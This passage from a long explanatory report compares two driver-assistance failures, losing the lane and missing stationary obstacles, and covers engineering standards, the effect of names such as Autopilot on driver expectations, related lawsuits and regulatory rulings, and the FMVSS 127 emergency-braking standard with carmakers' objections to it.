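In most of the seconds without a warning, the driver was already steering, usually through a sharp turn. In the other 22 per cent, the car was keeping its lane even though the camera could not detect the markings adequately. It moved sideways by more than half a metre within the next three seconds in 46 per cent of these cases, compared with 6 per cent when the display and the camera both indicated a clear lane. Some of that movement may be measurement error, because the position came from the same low-confidence camera. The recordings came from a collection of difficult drives, so an ordinary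 commute should produce fewer of these moments.

Even when the car signals that it has stopped steering, the driver may not notice. AAA found in 2025 that drivers could miss the icons and sounds used for this, particularly when they were looking at the road. In 111 of the crashes in NHTSA's Autopilot investigation, the car left its lane or the road after the driver had switched off the steering by accident.

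A car that recognises an obstacle late can still give a late warning. AAA's *Evaluation of Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2020) describes a test in which three cars drove at about 30 mph towards a dummy car parked halfway into their lane. They warned the driver in eight of nine runs but hit the dummy in six. The Kia's warnings came on average less than a second before it would have reached the dummy. A car that doesn't recognise the obstacle at all gives no warning.

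### How much time is left?

Suppose a car 1.9 m wide is driving in the middle of a lane 3.6 m wide, which leaves 0.85 m on each side. If it drifts sideways at 0.3 m/s, it reaches the line after about 2.8 seconds (0.85 ÷ 0.3).

If the road bends and the car goes straight on, it leaves the lane faster. For a gentle bend, the distance it moves sideways relative to the road is approximately:

sideways distance = (speed × time)² ÷ (2 × radius of the bend)

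At 70 mph (31.3 m/s) on a bend with a 1,000 m radius, the car drifts 0.85 m sideways over 41 m of road, in about 1.3 seconds. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to respond after a short glance away would already be over the line.

| What happens at 70 mph | Time available |
|---|---|
| The car goes straight on at a bend with a 1,000 m radius | 1.3 s to the line |
| A vehicle two seconds ahead moves aside and reveals a stopped car | 2.0 s to impact |
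| The car drifts sideways at 0.3 m/s | 2.8 s to the line |
| A stopped car is in plain view 150 m ahead | 4.8 s to impact |

A driver may have several seconds to notice a stopped car but barely one second to notice that the steering has stopped following a bend, so the time available to notice the problem doesn't alone distinguish the two failures.

A driver needs less time to correct the steering than to stop for an obstacle. A small turn of the wheel can bring a drifting car back into its lane, whereas stopping from 70 mph takes about 61 m of hard braking after the driver has reacted. The driver may also feel the car drift or hear a rumble strip. A lane departure warning is less dependable because it generally uses the same camera as lane assist, and worn paint can disable both at once.

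A car can cross the line without crashing. With a hard shoulder 3 m wide, the car that drifts at 0.3 m/s takes nearly 13 seconds to reach the shoulder's far edge, and the car that goes straight on at the bend takes 2.8 seconds. If a lorry is in the next lane, there may be no extra time after the car crosses the line.

### How bad is the likely result?

If a barrier runs along the far edge of that hard shoulder, the car that goes straight on hits it at an angle of only about 5 degrees. It is moving along the barrier at about 70 mph but towards it at only about 6 mph. The car may scrape along the barrier or spin back into traffic, which is dangerous, but it doesn't lose all its speed at once. A car that drives into the back of a stopped lorry hits it at the full 70 mph.

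Much of this advantage disappears if there is no barrier, or if the car crosses into oncoming traffic, where the speeds of both vehicles combine in a head-on collision. IIHS estimated in 2018 that preventing lane-departure crashes could save nearly 8,000 lives in the United States in a typical year. Most of those crashes did not involve a failure of lane assist, but they show how often leaving the lane is fatal.

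The fatal Tesla crash at Mountain View combined both failures, because the steering error turned a barrier beside the road into a stationary obstacle.

Missing an obstacle is more severe on average than losing the lane, at least on a motorway with barriers, because the car is already heading straight for something solid. On a narrow road with trees and oncoming lorries, losing the lane could easily be as bad.

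### Did the maker disclose the limit?

Drivers can learn some limits of lane assist by using it. If hands-free driving does not turn on when a road lacks clear markings, the driver finds out that the feature needs them.

Drivers depend more on the manual for warnings about stationary vehicles. The makers of all five cars that IIHS tested in 2018 warned in their manuals that adaptive cruise control may not brake for vehicles that were already stopped when they came into sensor range. AAA quotes Subaru's manual for the 2020 Outback, which lists slow and stopped vehicles among the things the car's cameras may have difficulty detecting. According to BMW's manual for the 2019 X7, the system doesn't detect a vehicle ahead until that vehicle is completely in the same lane.

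Ford's manual for the Mach-E was less informative. It left out the 65 mph limit on cruise control's response to stationary vehicles, and it gave the car's top speed as the highest speed at which forward collision warning and emergency braking could detect vehicles. According to the NTSB, it did not specifically address the limits of those two systems with stationary vehicles. A careful reader could have concluded that the car would respond to a stopped vehicle at any speed, although Ford did not expect it to do so at high speed in the dark.

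The 65 mph limit would have been easy to disclose, since it is a single number that a driver can compare with the speedometer. Most other limits are harder to describe. In AAA's 2020 test, the BMW hit the dummy at nearly 29 mph without any warning in one run and stopped more than a metre short of it in another. An owner could not learn from a manual which result to expect, and a driver who had seen only the second run would have wrongly expected the car to stop every time.

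The San Antonio case suggests that disclosing a system's limits is not enough, since the driver seems to have understood what BlueCruise could and couldn't do. Becker, Nasser and Brewer (2020), in *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications*, argue that designers should build safety measures into a system instead of relying mainly on extra operator training. They were writing about professional bus drivers, and the argument is stronger for car owners, who may never read the manual.

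### How do engineering standards classify the two failures?

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes two voluntary standards that matter here. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a car's electronics malfunction, for instance because a sensor breaks or a program crashes. Engineers rate each hazard on three scales:

- *Severity* is how badly the hazard could hurt people, from 0 to 3.
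- *Exposure* is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, from 0 to 4.
- *Controllability* is how hard it is for the driver or someone else to prevent harm, from 0 to 3. A rating of 2 means that 90 to 99 per cent of drivers could manage it, and 3 means that fewer could.

The ratings determine an *Automotive Safety Integrity Level* from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous engineering. If none of the ratings is zero, their sum gives the level: 7 is A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D. For sums below 7, the standard requires only ordinary quality management.

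Becker, Nasser and Brewer applied this method to nine groups of driver-assistance and partial-automation features on a city bus, including emergency braking, adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. They identified 18 hazards. Steering hazards received a C for buses, compared with a B for cars, while other hazards generally received similar levels for both. Engineers therefore don't treat a steering malfunction as trivial.

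The next table applies the method to braking at motorway speed. The ratings are rough guesses to show how it works, not published results.

| Malfunction | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car doesn't brake for a stopped vehicle, and nearly all drivers would brake in time | 3 | 2 | 1 | None |
| The car doesn't brake for a stopped vehicle, and many drivers would not brake in time | 3 | 2 | 3 | B |
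| The car brakes hard for nothing, with traffic close behind | 2 | 4 | 2 | B |

Missed braking scores low on exposure because stopped vehicles are rare on a motorway, while false braking scores high because there is often a car behind. If the engineers also assume an attentive driver, the method requires more effort to prevent false braking than missed braking. ISO 26262 encourages that assumption because its controllability rating, as Becker, Nasser and Brewer note, is based on a driver who is fit to drive and appropriately trained. But a driver who is neither drunk nor tired may still respond too late after watching a car steer itself for an hour.

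In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018), Becker, Yount and colleagues applied the standard to lane centring alone. One hazard they analysed was steering too little and leaving the lane or the road. They derived five safety goals and 47 functional safety requirements, including some for the sensors that check whether the driver is paying attention. In the appendices, NHTSA reports a review that found no recalls directly attributable to lane keeping or lane centring. Far fewer cars had these features then, so the absence of recalls is weak evidence that the features were safe.

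All of these ratings concern malfunctions. If Ford's cruise control ignored a stationary vehicle at 75 mph, it did not malfunction, because Ford had designed it to ignore stationary vehicles at that speed. A working camera that fails to find worn lane markings has not malfunctioned either, so ISO 26262 covers neither case.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, fills this gap. It covers "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns the risk from systems that work as built but aren't good enough for the situation, and from misuse that designers could reasonably foresee. It sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the designers know about them. Designers have to reduce the risk from known hazards to an acceptable level and search for unknown ones.

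ISO 21448 puts losing the lane and missing an obstacle in the same category, and designers have to show that the remaining risk from each is reasonable. Because the standard includes foreseeable misuse, they can't assume that the driver is watching. Some of the hazards are known, such as worn markings for lane assist and stationary vehicles for cruise control. Others, such as an overturned trailer at an odd angle, may be unknown until a car hits one.

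### Which differences are of kind, and which of degree?

The clearest difference in kind is that a system can detect that it has lost the lane markings, but not that it has missed an obstacle. Lane markings are supposed to be there, so software can treat their absence as a problem. It can't treat the absence of a detected lorry as a problem, because most lanes have no lorry standing in them. Better displays could warn drivers about more lost markings, but they can't show an obstacle that the car hasn't detected.

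Some lane-keeping failures should be grouped with missed obstacles. A car that follows the wrong line, like one that misses a stopped lorry, shows no sign of failure.

The two failures differ in degree in how much time the driver has to react and how severe the outcome is. Both depend on the road, the speed and what is beside the lane. Losing the lane on a bend can leave the driver less time than missing a stopped car in plain view. Whether drivers are told about a limitation depends on the manufacturer. Other carmakers had warned about stationary vehicles in their manuals for years, and Ford could have printed the 65 mph limit in its own.

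## What does a name such as Autopilot lead people to expect?

Owners learn a feature's name long before they read about its limits in the manual, if they read it at all. People have argued about the name Autopilot since Tesla announced the feature in 2014.

Tesla's defenders consider the name "Autopilot" accurate because an aircraft autopilot also needs a pilot to watch it, and nobody takes the word to mean that an airliner needs no crew. Critics answer that very few car buyers have flown a plane, and that buyers take the name to mean that the car drives itself. Both sides could be right, since buyers may not know how an aircraft autopilot works.

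### What an aircraft autopilot does about obstacles

An aircraft autopilot does almost nothing on its own to avoid obstacles. A simple one holds a heading and an altitude. An airliner's can also follow a programmed route and, at a suitably equipped airport, land the plane. Both control the aircraft's path without checking for obstacles. An autopilot set to hold 5,000 feet on a heading towards a 6,000-foot mountain will fly into it unless the pilot intervenes.

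Airliners rely on separate systems for that danger. One compares the plane's position with a terrain database and warns the crew when the ground is too close. Another exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision looks likely. On most airliners the pilots fly that manoeuvre themselves, although some newer Airbus models can do it automatically.

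The comparison with aviation is accurate in this respect, since neither an aircraft autopilot nor a cruise control that ignores stationary vehicles will reliably avoid what is ahead. But buyers would be unlikely to guess that the word has this meaning, so a company that intended it would have had good reason to tell them.

Pilots also have more space and time to react than drivers do. Air traffic controllers normally keep airliners at least 5 nautical miles (9 km) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, so an aircraft in cruise almost never has anything stationary in front of it. If that separation fails, the collision-avoidance system typically gives the crew an instruction 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be at their closest, and the crew should begin to follow it within about 5 seconds. To give a driver 15 seconds' warning at 70 mph, a car would have to recognise a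 stopped lorry 470 m away. In San Antonio, the Ford's driver got no warning of the Honda.

Airline pilots train on the particular type of aircraft they fly, and examiners test them in a simulator every 6 to 12 months, including on what to do when the automation fails. An airliner normally has two pilots, one of whom is explicitly assigned to monitor. A car owner can start using partial automation on the drive home from the showroom, without comparable training or testing.

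### What people think the names mean

The best-known evidence on names comes from IIHS, the insurers' research institute. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers about five partial automation systems then on sale: Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, and Traffic Jam Assist, a name Audi and Acura both used. Interviewers gave only the system's name, without the brand or a description. Each person was asked about two systems chosen at random (AASHTO Journal, *IIHS Studies Find Motorists Get 'Confused' by Vehicle Automation Technology*) and judged whether various things would be safe to do while using them.

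Forty-eight per cent of people who heard the name Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. InsideEVs' *IIHS* gives figures of 33 per cent for ProPILOT Assist and 27 per cent for Super Cruise. The figure for Traffic Jam Assist was 21 per cent. Six per cent thought they could safely nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3 per cent for the other systems.

About 800 people must have answered for each name, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 5 percentage points between two names on the hands-off question. The 15-point gap between Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. The napping figures are weaker evidence, because a few people in any telephone survey mishear the question or answer carelessly.

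The answers had little to do with the systems' actual abilities. Super Cruise was the only one of the five that allowed drivers to take their hands off the wheel, yet it scored well below Autopilot. The Truth About Cars' *Some Drivers Still Oblivious About Automated Systems, IIHS Faults the Name Game* (2019) quotes IIHS as pointing out that all five needed an attentive driver and none could reliably manage lane keeping and speed in every situation.

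Tesla told Digital Trends that the survey was "not representative of the perceptions of Tesla owners". That's a fair objection, because most respondents had presumably never used any of these systems, and someone who has driven a Tesla for a month has better information about the system than its name.

IIHS later surveyed people who did have that experience: roughly 200 regular users each of Super Cruise, Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli reported in 2022 that 53 per cent of Super Cruise users, 42 per cent of Autopilot users and 12 per cent of ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving.

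These results weaken Tesla's objection, since more than four in ten Autopilot users still had badly wrong expectations. But they also suggest that names don't fully explain what users expect. People unfamiliar with the systems expected less of Super Cruise than of Autopilot, yet Super Cruise users were at least as confident as Tesla's. With 200 people in each group, an 11-point gap could just about be due to chance. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, and Cadillac's advertisements showed them doing so. Months of driving hands-free probably affect users' expectations more than the name does. The low figure for ProPILOT Assist could be due to the word "Assist", but that system also required hands on the wheel and did less.

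Naming experiments can avoid some of this confusion by keeping the system the same. In a 2020 study for the AAA Foundation, Singer and Jenness taught 90 people about a single partial automation system, calling it "AutonoDrive" for some and "DriveAssist" for others. In the AutonoDrive group, 42 per cent overestimated what the car could do, compared with 11 per cent in the DriveAssist group. However, the AutonoDrive training emphasised what the system could do, while the DriveAssist training emphasised its limits and the driver's duties. The study therefore measured the combined effect of name and training, which is arguably closer to what happens in a showroom.

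Many people overestimate what cars can do, whatever the driving system is called. In a 2018 survey by Euro NCAP, Global NCAP and the British insurers' research centre Thatcham, 71 per cent of car owners in seven countries thought they could already buy a self-driving car, though none was on sale. Buyers who already believe this can easily take a name such as Autopilot to mean that the car drives itself.

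### Does the name change how people drive?

These studies all recorded what people said, so they don't show whether drivers look away from the road more often when their car's screen says "Autopilot" than when the same car's screen says "Drive Assist". To find out, researchers would have to give people identical cars, randomly assign the name shown on the screen, and film the drivers for several weeks.

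Tesla sells its driver-assistance software as "Full Self-Driving" in Hong Kong and under a different name in mainland China. ArenaEV's *Tesla rebrands FSD in China to Tesla Assisted Driving* describes the software as exactly the same in both places. Comparing crashes in the two places would still show very little about the effect of the name, because the roads, traffic laws and drivers also differ.

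Existing driving studies suggest that a modest name offers limited protection. Volvo's Pilot Assist has a fairly modest name, but the drivers IIHS followed for a month took both hands off the wheel far more often when using it than when driving manually. The San Antonio driver was using BlueCruise, whose name contains neither "auto" nor "self", and seems to have known its limits.

A name probably matters most at the start, when it may influence whether someone buys the feature, how they first try it and whether they read the manual. After that, their expectations come mainly from how the car behaves. NHTSA (2024) attributed drivers' confidence in Autopilot mainly to how easily it switched on and how firmly it controlled the car. The agency's longer analysis of the crashes also criticised the name, and noted that competitors generally preferred words such as "assist", "sense" or "team".

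### "Hands free driving for the car you already have"

Buyers usually encounter a name alongside advertising. In May 2024 an NHTSA official complained to Tesla by email that the company's public statements implied its cars could drive themselves, while its manuals and its briefings to the agency said the cars needed supervision. Krisher (2024) reports in *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive* that the agency asked Tesla to "revisit its communications".

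NHTSA has since drawn attention to the same kind of conflict at comma.ai, whose openpilot software it is investigating over five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles. Lambert reports that in its opening document the agency quotes the company's promises of "hands free driving for the car you already have", a 15-minute installation and software that can "drive for hours without intervention". In its small print, the company tells the driver to stay alert and be ready to take over at all times. IT之家 reports that on its website the company describes openpilot's functions as similar to those of Autopilot and Super Cruise, but also warns that drivers must always be able to retake control at once by pressing a pedal or the cancel button.

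The claim about driving for hours may well be true and still mislead buyers. Three hours of motorway at 70 mph is 210 miles, and on most such trips nothing is standing in the lane, so software that missed every stopped vehicle could still finish without anyone intervening. A buyer would naturally take the claim as evidence of general competence, but it is evidence only of how well the software steers and follows traffic.

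Telling drivers to stay alert doesn't correct that impression, because it doesn't explain why they need to. If the warning were "The car may not brake for a stationary vehicle," drivers would at least know what to watch for. Comma.ai does mention stationary vehicles on its website, but as something that may affect performance, which understates the risk of driving into one.

### Is "Autopilot" false advertising?

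The test in advertising law is generally what ordinary buyers are likely to understand by a word, not whether an expert could defend it, so the aviation argument has had limited success.

In Germany, the Wettbewerbszentrale, a trade body that polices unfair competition, sued Tesla over its website. In July 2020 the Munich Regional Court barred Tesla from using the phrases "Autopilot inclusive" and "full potential for autonomous driving" there, because it found that they created a false impression of what the cars could do and what German law allowed. This first-instance judgment was open to appeal, so it doesn't settle how German law treats the word "Autopilot".

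California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, objected to Tesla's names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and to a sentence on the company's website about trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found the two names misleading and unlawful. The judge wrote that the naming "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026).

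The aviation defence relies on the ambiguity of "autopilot", which has a technical meaning that Tesla can cite when challenged and a popular meaning that buyers act on.

The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days each. On 16 December 2025, the California DMV accepted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla had already replaced the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

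On 17 February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and would keep its licences. Tesla had already gone to court to overturn the finding, objecting in a filing dated 13 February that the department had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). No ruling on that suit has been reported, so the finding stands for now.

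Buyers who want their money back have had less success. Owners in California are suing Tesla over its claim that cars sold since October 2016 had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. A district judge let them sue as a group, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision on 16 October 2026. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the judges held that the owners could not show that every buyer had seen the claim. The judges did not decide whether the claim was false, and the case continues. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the owners have asked the full court to reconsider.

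That reasoning would be harder to apply to a product's name. Some buyers may never have read a sentence about hardware on a website, but anyone who pays for a feature called Full Self-Driving has seen that name.

### The parked SUV in Key Largo

*Benavides v. Tesla*, the most important American verdict on Autopilot so far, concerns a crash into a stationary vehicle. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

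McGee said afterwards that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to warn him and brake if something was in front of it. Tesla blamed McGee alone, pointing out that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrides the cruise control's braking.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of the compensation as $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, a third of the total of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

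In his closing argument at the trial, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said that Tesla's decision to use the term "Autopilot" at all showed it was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. The jury also heard Elon Musk's public claims about the system. Tesla later argued that it was unfair for the jury to hear them, but the trial judge, Beth Bloom, rejected the argument and upheld the verdict in February 2026, as Electrek (2026) reports.

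The jury considered the car's design and Tesla's warnings together and did not say how much weight it gave the name, so the verdict is not a ruling on the word itself. The jury also assigned the other 67 per cent of the blame to McGee, so it evidently didn't think that misleading marketing excused him for looking for a phone while driving at 62 mph.

Tesla has appealed, and on 9 July 2026 several outside groups filed briefs supporting it. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million, counting only Tesla's share of the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objected to any legal duty to fit safety features that are not yet standard in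 the industry. The appeal was still pending in August, and no decision has been reported since.

### Rules about names

Some governments have acted without waiting for lawsuits. In April 2025, China's industry ministry told carmakers to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" when advertising driver assistance. The previous month, a Xiaomi SU7 that had been using driver assistance hit a concrete barrier on a motorway, killing three people.

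Tesla renamed its system in China from "FSD Intelligent Assisted Driving" to "Intelligent Assisted Driving" in 2025, and then to "Tesla Assisted Driving" in 2026, according to ArenaEV.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates two criminal offences. One is using restricted terms to market a vehicle that the government has not authorised as self-driving. The other covers marketing that is likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can safely drive itself, whatever words it uses. In 2025 the government consulted on which terms to restrict, and its suggestions included "self-driving" and "driverless". At the time, it planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. The second offence is probably more useful, since companies could respond to a list of banned words by finding new ones.

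The Dutch vehicle authority approved a restricted version of Tesla's software in April 2026 but added that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving". FSD stands for "Full Self-Driving", so the regulator was contradicting the name of the product it approved. In October Tesla began calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites but kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" on its American site, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026).

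### What a plainer name can do

People expect little from "lane assist" because the name describes one narrow task and implies that the car only helps with it. Someone who has never used the feature can guess that it helps keep the car in its lane while a person drives. Nothing in the name suggests that it will detect a lorry in the lane. When the feature loses track of a faded line, the driver may be annoyed but is unlikely to feel deceived.

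"Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" don't name a specific task, so people have to work out for themselves what the feature can and can't do. Many would assume that it avoids obstacles, since that is part of driving.

A modest name can still mislead. "Adaptive cruise control" doesn't indicate that the feature may adapt to moving vehicles and ignore stopped ones. Tesla's "Traffic-Aware Cruise Control" is no clearer, since most people would count a queue of stationary cars as traffic. "Automatic emergency braking" may be the most misleading of all on this point, although safety organisations recommend it as a standard term. A buyer would consider approaching a stopped car at 75 mph an emergency, but Ford did not expect its system to brake reliably in that situation in the dark.

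Renaming a feature also doesn't change how the software works. In early 2026 a Tesla update changed "Navigate on Autopilot" to "Navigate with Auto Steering", and Tesla stressed that only the text had changed, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026). The same update renamed the main menu's "Autopilot" section "Self-Driving", which is hardly less misleading.

A better name can at most help drivers avoid more of the stopped vehicles that the car misses. If a new name cut the share of these that drivers also fail to avoid from 5 per cent to 4 per cent, there would be a fifth fewer crashes, which would be a very good result for a change of name. But the car would still miss as many stopped vehicles as before. The people in those vehicles, or standing beside them as Benavides and Angulo were, cannot influence what the driver believes about the approaching car.

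## What do tests and laws require when something is standing in the lane?

Tests and laws can protect the people in a stopped vehicle by pushing carmakers to build cars that brake for it, whatever drivers expect their cars to do. Rating programmes publish scores that buyers can compare, so a carmaker whose cars do badly may lose sales. Laws go further, because a carmaker can't legally sell a new car that doesn't meet them.

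### The tests that the Ford passed

NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), IIHS and Euro NCAP have tested emergency braking for about a decade. Each programme includes a test in which a car drives towards the back of a dummy car standing in its lane. Other tests use a dummy car that moves slowly or brakes. According to NTSB, the 2022 Mach-E did well in all three programmes, but the tests' top speeds were far below the speeds in the fatal crashes.

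The distances in this table again assume a half-second delay and hard braking at 8 m/s².

| Test or road | Speed | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| US NCAP and IIHS braking tests | 25 mph | 13 m |
| Euro NCAP tests | 50 mph | 42 m |
| San Antonio crash | 74.7 mph | 86 m |
| Top speed of hands-free BlueCruise | 80 mph | 98 m |

US NCAP also tested collision warnings, at up to 45 mph.

A car could have passed all the braking tests without recognising anything more than about 42 m away. At that distance, a bridge 5 m above the road is nearly 7 degrees above the horizontal, which makes it much easier to tell from a stopped vehicle than it would be from farther away. A good score was therefore poor evidence of what the car would do at 75 mph.

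The tests have become harder since then. In April 2025, IIHS published a protocol that raised its top test speed to 43 mph. In December 2024, NHTSA decided to make its emergency braking tests stricter and to start rating lane keeping and other features from the 2026 model year. NHTSA (2025) then postponed the changes by one model year.

Euro NCAP has added cut-out tests, in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals another one. According to the NTSB, the 2024 version runs at up to 56 mph, and the revealed vehicle is moving. The NTSB concludes that the current tests don't cover either Ford crash, because in each the Ford was travelling at motorway speed and the other vehicle was stationary.

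### What the American braking standard requires

No US law set a performance standard for the 2022 Ford's emergency braking. Nearly all new cars had the feature anyway, because in 2016 twenty carmakers promised to fit a low-speed version. They have now finished fitting it to heavier pickups and vans too, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

In 2021 Congress ordered the government to set a minimum standard, which NHTSA issued in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127). It covers new cars and other light vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, and most manufacturers must comply from September 2029.

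*Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, as published in the eCFR, requires less than summaries of it commonly suggest. These summaries, including NTSB's, describe it as requiring cars to avoid a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, day and night.

| What the car must do about a stopped vehicle | Speed | Does the driver brake? | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid touching it | 6 to 50 mph | No | Daylight |
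| Avoid touching it | 43 to 62 mph | Yes, 1 second after the warning | Daylight |
| Warn and brake, with no set reduction in speed | 6 to 90 mph | Not specified | Daylight or darkness |

The car has to stop by itself only at speeds up to 50 mph. In the faster runs, the tester presses the brake pedal a second after the collision warning to imitate a driver responding to it. NHTSA's tests in darkness use dummy pedestrians, not dummy cars.

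NTSB concluded that the standard addresses the circumstances of both Ford crashes. But at 72 and 75 mph in the dark, only the last row of the table would have applied, and a car could satisfy it by braking just before impact. NTSB acknowledges that the benefit at such speeds is "speculative". It says that at the posted 45 mph, the standard would have required the car in Philadelphia to avoid the Elantra completely. The standard does require this at 45 mph, but it tests for it in daylight, and the crash happened at 3:16 am.

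The track is also much simpler than a motorway. The car approaches in a straight line on dry tarmac, with clean sensors and no low sun ahead. The dummy faces the same way as the car, in the middle of its path, and the measured approach starts five seconds away, or 139 m at 62 mph. There are no bridges or signs overhead, or other objects within 7.4 m on either side. These conditions make the test repeatable, which matters because failing it can make a car illegal to sell. But they also remove most of the clutter that leads designers to distrust stationary radar echoes. Nor does the test include a cut-out, in which a vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals the obstacle.

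To discourage carmakers from passing by making their systems brake at everything, NHTSA added two tests for false braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that road crews lay over trenches. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. It must not add braking of 0.25 g or more in either. (One g is 9.8 m/s², the acceleration of gravity.)

FMVSS 127 also addresses weaknesses that investigators found in real cars. It bans a switch like the one that let Mach-E drivers turn off emergency braking, with exceptions for police vehicles, towing, some off-road driving and cases where another system would interfere with the braking. The car must also tell the driver if dirt or anything else blocking a sensor brings its performance below the standard.

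### Braking from 146 feet

The NTSB's example of a car that starts braking 146 feet from a stopped vehicle is an estimate of what the standard might achieve at higher speeds. It assumes full braking at 1 g, after 0.2 seconds for the brakes to build up. A car at 62 mph (27.7 m/s) covers about 5.5 m in those 0.2 seconds and needs another 39 m to stop, for a total of just under 45 m, or 146 feet.

From 74 mph, as mentioned earlier, the same braking leaves an impact at about 39 mph. That may seem high for a car that was going only 12 mph faster, but stopping distance depends on the square of the speed. Ignoring the time the brakes take to build up:

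impact speed ≈ √(74² − 62²) ≈ 40 mph

But a car that meets FMVSS 127 might not brake that early. The standard doesn't specify a distance at which braking must begin, and in the 62 mph test the driver also presses the brake.

In the 50 mph test the car must brake without the driver's help, and on NTSB's assumptions it has to start braking about 30 m from the stopped vehicle. If it also started 30 m away at 74 mph, it would hit the vehicle at about 55 mph. Its software might instead start braking at a fixed time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. Thirty metres at 50 mph is about 1.3 seconds, and at 74 mph a car covers 44 m in that time, almost exactly NTSB's 146 feet. Braking from that distance, it would hit the vehicle at about 40 mph. The standard leaves this choice to the carmaker, so two cars that both pass the test could hit a stopped vehicle at these different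 speeds. Both figures assume that the car recognises the vehicle in time, which the Fords failed to do.

### What the carmakers object to

Toyota, Volkswagen and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers in the United States, asked NHTSA to reconsider the standard. NHTSA (2024) answered their objections in detail, made some technical changes and rejected their other requests.

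The Alliance argued that the no-contact requirement was not practicable. Only one car in NHTSA's 2023 research had avoided contact at every speed and in every scenario, and even that car failed some runs of the hardest test, in which the vehicle ahead brakes. NHTSA replied that the law lets it force manufacturers to develop better technology. The car cost less than the market average, its makers hadn't designed it to meet the standard, and any contact it made with the dummy was at about 3 mph or less. NHTSA also pointed to IIHS's test in which vehicles approach a stationary car at 43 mph. The share of vehicles that avoided the target in every run rose from 10 per cent for 2023 models to 56 per cent for 2024 models.

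That is fast progress, although 43 mph is well short of 62 mph, and it shows that many cars still failed an easier test.

The manufacturers also wanted more than one attempt, for instance a pass for avoiding the dummy in five runs out of seven. That would make the test much easier to pass. If each run is independent, a car that avoids the dummy 95 per cent of the time has about a 70 per cent chance of getting through seven runs without contact, but a better than 99 per cent chance of succeeding in at least five. NHTSA refused, so carmakers have to build systems that almost never fail on the track.

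Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h (6 mph). NHTSA refused this too, saying that any contact reduces the benefit. It estimated that the change would cause 2,192 more minor injuries and one more death a year among pedestrians. For collisions between vehicles, it conceded that its low-speed injury data were too limited for a precise figure.

The manufacturers' most serious objection is that the rule would lead to more false braking and more rear-end collisions, because a car has to start braking earlier at higher speeds. The Alliance complained that NHTSA had not tried to quantify this risk. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) quotes the Alliance's president, John Bozzella, as saying that the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers".

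NHTSA called the risk of more false braking speculative, because none of the companies had supplied data showing an increase. But NHTSA had no data on this either, and its analysis assumed that the rate would stay the same as in current cars. The carmakers are probably right that false braking would increase, unless better sensors and software prevent it. NHTSA's strongest reply is that it estimated the standard's benefits at 17 to 21 times its costs, so false braking would have to become much more harmful before the standard did more harm than good.

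If a particular model brakes too often when nothing is in the way, NHTSA proposes to deal with it through recalls, as it has before. The Alliance considers it unfair to make a fault more likely and then recall cars for it. NHTSA answers that the standard doesn't require any car to brake needlessly, and that a manufacturer's good intentions are no defence against a recall.

### A deadline that may move to 2031

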